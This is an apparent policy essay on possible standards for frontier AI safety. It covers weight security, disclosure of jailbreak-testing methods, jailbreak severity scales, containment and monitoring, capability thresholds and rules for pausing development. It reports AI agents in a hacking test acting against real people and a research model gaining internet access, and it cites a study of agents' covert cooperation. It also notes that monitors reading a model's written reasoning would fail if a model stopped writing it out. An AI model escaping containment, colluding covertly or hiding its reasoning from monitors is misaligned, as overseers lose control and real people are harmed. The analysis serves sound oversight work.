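Securing model weights does best on the four tests. Security engineers largely agree on the ordinary measures, such as limiting who can copy the weights and watching for large transfers of data. ISO and IEC already have a general standard for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, which companies have used for two decades. An auditor can inspect access records, and a hired team can try to break in. The developer also has its own reason to invest, since a thief could give a rival a model that was very expensive to train.

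That reason weakens at the upper levels. A developer might rationally pay for protection against criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service, because much of the harm from the second kind of theft would fall on other people. Stronger security also slows down the developer's own researchers. A standard could therefore do most good at level 4, where the public needs more protection than the company would choose to buy. But an auditor can be less certain at that level, because surviving a simulated attack by ten people is weak evidence that a system would survive a real one by a hundred. RAND thought that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of further investment, so a level 5 requirement would be a research goal for now.

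### Saying how a test was done

Two honest evaluators can give the same model very different scores, so a score is of little use without its method. For example, two outside testers measure safeguards differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack attempt gets past a model's chemical-weapons safeguards, which is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The non-profit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

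Both measures are reasonable, but either could mislead a careless reader. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about half the time. Against Gemini 4 Neon, the attacker would succeed about 95% of the time. A buyer needs to know how many attempts the tester allowed and whether the model's provider would have blocked the account after the tenth.

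A standard could require evaluators to publish these conditions. The network of government institutes has already agreed on what to record for automated tests, without settling which score is too dangerous. Evaluators can publish their methods without spoiling a test. Gray Swan, for example, publishes the method behind each result but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

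Governments don't always disclose as much. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August but is not releasing it. Officials may have good reason to withhold a test question about nerve agents, but it is less clear why they would need to withhold the number of attempts a model gets.

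Developers also benefit, because customers and regulators can give more weight to a good result when they know how the company got it. A company with a bad result benefits from being vague, so the rule should apply to all developers.

### Rating jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Finders and developers often disagree about how serious one is. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, yet he reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the labs listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act.

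In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating for AI jailbreaks. It covers how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope and ease of deployment*). The Forum modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10. According to the security company Intigriti, a non-profit group of incident-response teams owns CVSS, and the score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. Security teams use it to decide which flaws to fix first.

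Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, when it put its Claude Fable 5 model back on sale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to write the draft, so the Forum's scheme may well have grown out of it. Anthropic scores a jailbreak for cyberattacks on four scales.

| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds experts up |
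| Breadth | It works for a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skill and effort to turn it into an attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and can then raise that level but not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

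Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that let attackers take over a huge number of servers. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, even though the model does exactly the same thing, because attackers could now find the flaw with any scanner.

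Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what is already available makes sense when a company must decide which jailbreak to fix first. But if three developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the other two already offer, so all three ratings fall even though the danger to everyone else rises.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, scores jailbreaks quite differently. Its worked example has four parts.

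| What 0DIN measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies affected | 3 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.150 |
| Models affected | 7 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Subjects it works for | 2 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| Quality of the answers | 80% | 0.30 | 0.240 |

The contributions add up to 0.695, which 0DIN multiplies by 10 to get 6.95. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak that made every model output facts from a public textbook could therefore score close to 10 under 0DIN's method and zero under Anthropic's.

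Practitioners disagree about what to do next. Anthropic wants to agree on a rating and improve it with use. The engineering consortium MLCommons (2026) has instead started with a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model, and is holding off on a benchmark until the taxonomy is done. Each attack goes into exactly one category, so that two testers should label it the same way. Intigriti thinks that CVSS suits many security flaws in AI products, but that judgements about AI safety depend more on the customer. For example, a poem about poisons may be harmless in one product but unacceptable in a children's tutor.

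The history of CVSS gives some support to both. It spread even though its scores were never very consistent. When Julia Wunder and colleagues (2023) asked 59 users to score the same vulnerabilities a second time, 68% gave different severity ratings. An inconsistent score can still help a security team sort through a thousand flaws. The inconsistency is more worrying when a penalty depends on the score, as it did when the payment-card industry made merchants fail a security scan over any flaw that scored 4.0 or more. Jailbreak ratings therefore seem ready for a provisional document, such as an ISO/IEC Technical Specification, but a law or contract shouldn't yet depend on the difference between a 2 and a 3.

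### Containing and watching models

Most product safety standards cover what reaches the customer, but Britain's AI Security Institute thinks that AI risks now appear earlier, while developers are still training and testing a model, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out the technical practices the institute considers most urgent. The institute wants to develop these practices with the companies rather than impose requirements, and the results could later inform formal standards.

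The AI Security Institute learned about containment partly from its own mistake. During a test of hacking ability, it gave AI agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs they acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before it resumed most testing at the end of September: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design.

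OpenAI made similar changes after its own failures. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Two organisations with different interests have adopted much the same measures, which is a good sign that experts could agree on a standard. An auditor could check many of these measures by ordering a halt and timing it, or by trying to reach the internet from inside a test.

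A standard might require a named person to approve an agent's internet access during testing, restrict the agent to listed addresses and record everything it sends. A flat ban would go too far, since an agent without internet access may look less dangerous than it is. Developers have reason to accept the narrower rule, because a break-in during testing can lead to a lawsuit.

Monitoring is harder to judge. Lehane calls it the most urgent place for industry standards to start, and he wants developers to have to show that their safeguards work. But the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, that nobody understands their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. One such technique, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, would fail if future models reasoned without writing anything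 down.

Lehane's urgency and the institute's doubts are compatible if the standard doesn't prescribe a monitoring technique. It could require a developer to monitor its internal models as well as its public ones, keep the records for a set time and state what share of activity the monitor covers. These simple requirements might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters much sooner. A standard can't yet set a minimum for how much misbehaviour a monitor must catch, because no one knows how much there is.

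### Capability thresholds

The Oxford comparison of safety frameworks with international risk standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, shows that the frameworks and the standards fill gaps in each other.

| Subject | Developers' frameworks | ISO and IEC risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers for action | Name particular dangers and the capabilities that call for new safeguards | Leave the organisation to choose its own criteria |
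| Reasons for the triggers | Often missing | Required, in terms of how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Responsibility | Usually an officer or committee, with little said about resources | Top management, with separate oversight and enough resources |
| Serious incidents | Some include reporting channels | Not explicitly covered |
| Outside testing | Some include it | Rarely mentioned |
| Revision | Fairly frequent | Every five years at ISO, and every 3 to 12 at IEC |

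Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard require developers to justify each threshold, link it to the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide in advance how they might respond to a result, such as by strengthening safeguards, withholding a release or ending development. A committee could write these requirements today. An auditor could then tell if a company had skipped its reasoning, but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

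A common threshold is much further off. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach. Eight months later, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported that every member had a framework covering advanced cyber threats, but that setting and testing thresholds for them was challenging. The companies know the models best and have good reason to sound confident, which makes the difficulty they report more credible.

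Some practitioners would rather set a number soon and correct it later. The American proposal for federal hazard levels would allow six months. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of that post, developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, but does not specify the thresholds.

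Two laboratories could compute perplexity the same way if they agreed on the text and how to count the words. But perplexity measures general ability, not danger, so two models could score equally well even if only one had learned to design a pathogen. Because early choices easily become entrenched, the case seems stronger for standardising the reasons for a limit first and the number later, although each developer would keep choosing its own limit in the meantime.

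### Rules for pausing

For years, companies have wanted common rules on when to pause development. In a 2023 post, OpenAI called for public standards on when to stop a training run. All three developers' policies in an early METR comparison set conditions for halting development, but some frameworks in METR's later comparison did not. In September 2026, Lehane again asked for shared standards on when to slow or stop.

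A rule that tied a pause to a model's capabilities would fail nearly every test of readiness. It needs a common threshold, which nobody has, outsiders can't see most training, and a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals. An agreement among developers to stop together might also break competition law. OpenAI argues that a shared rule would let each company hold back with a clearer idea of what the others must do. Four browser makers followed the same reasoning in 2018 when they agreed to drop TLS 1.0, but anyone could check whether a browser still accepted it.

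Structured safety documents are a partial substitute. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce them before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It concedes that full safety cases, like those nuclear engineers write, remain an aspiration. Requiring the document wouldn't force anyone to stop training, but somebody would have to sign off on the decision to continue.

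A standard could require every developer to halt the affected work after a containment failure, find the cause, and record who allowed the work to restart. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access, and the AI Security Institute stopped its riskiest tests for a similar reason. Both waited until they had changed their controls, and neither needed to decide how dangerous its models were in general. Because an event rather than a forecast would trigger the pause, and it might last days or weeks, a developer could follow the rule even if its rivals did not.
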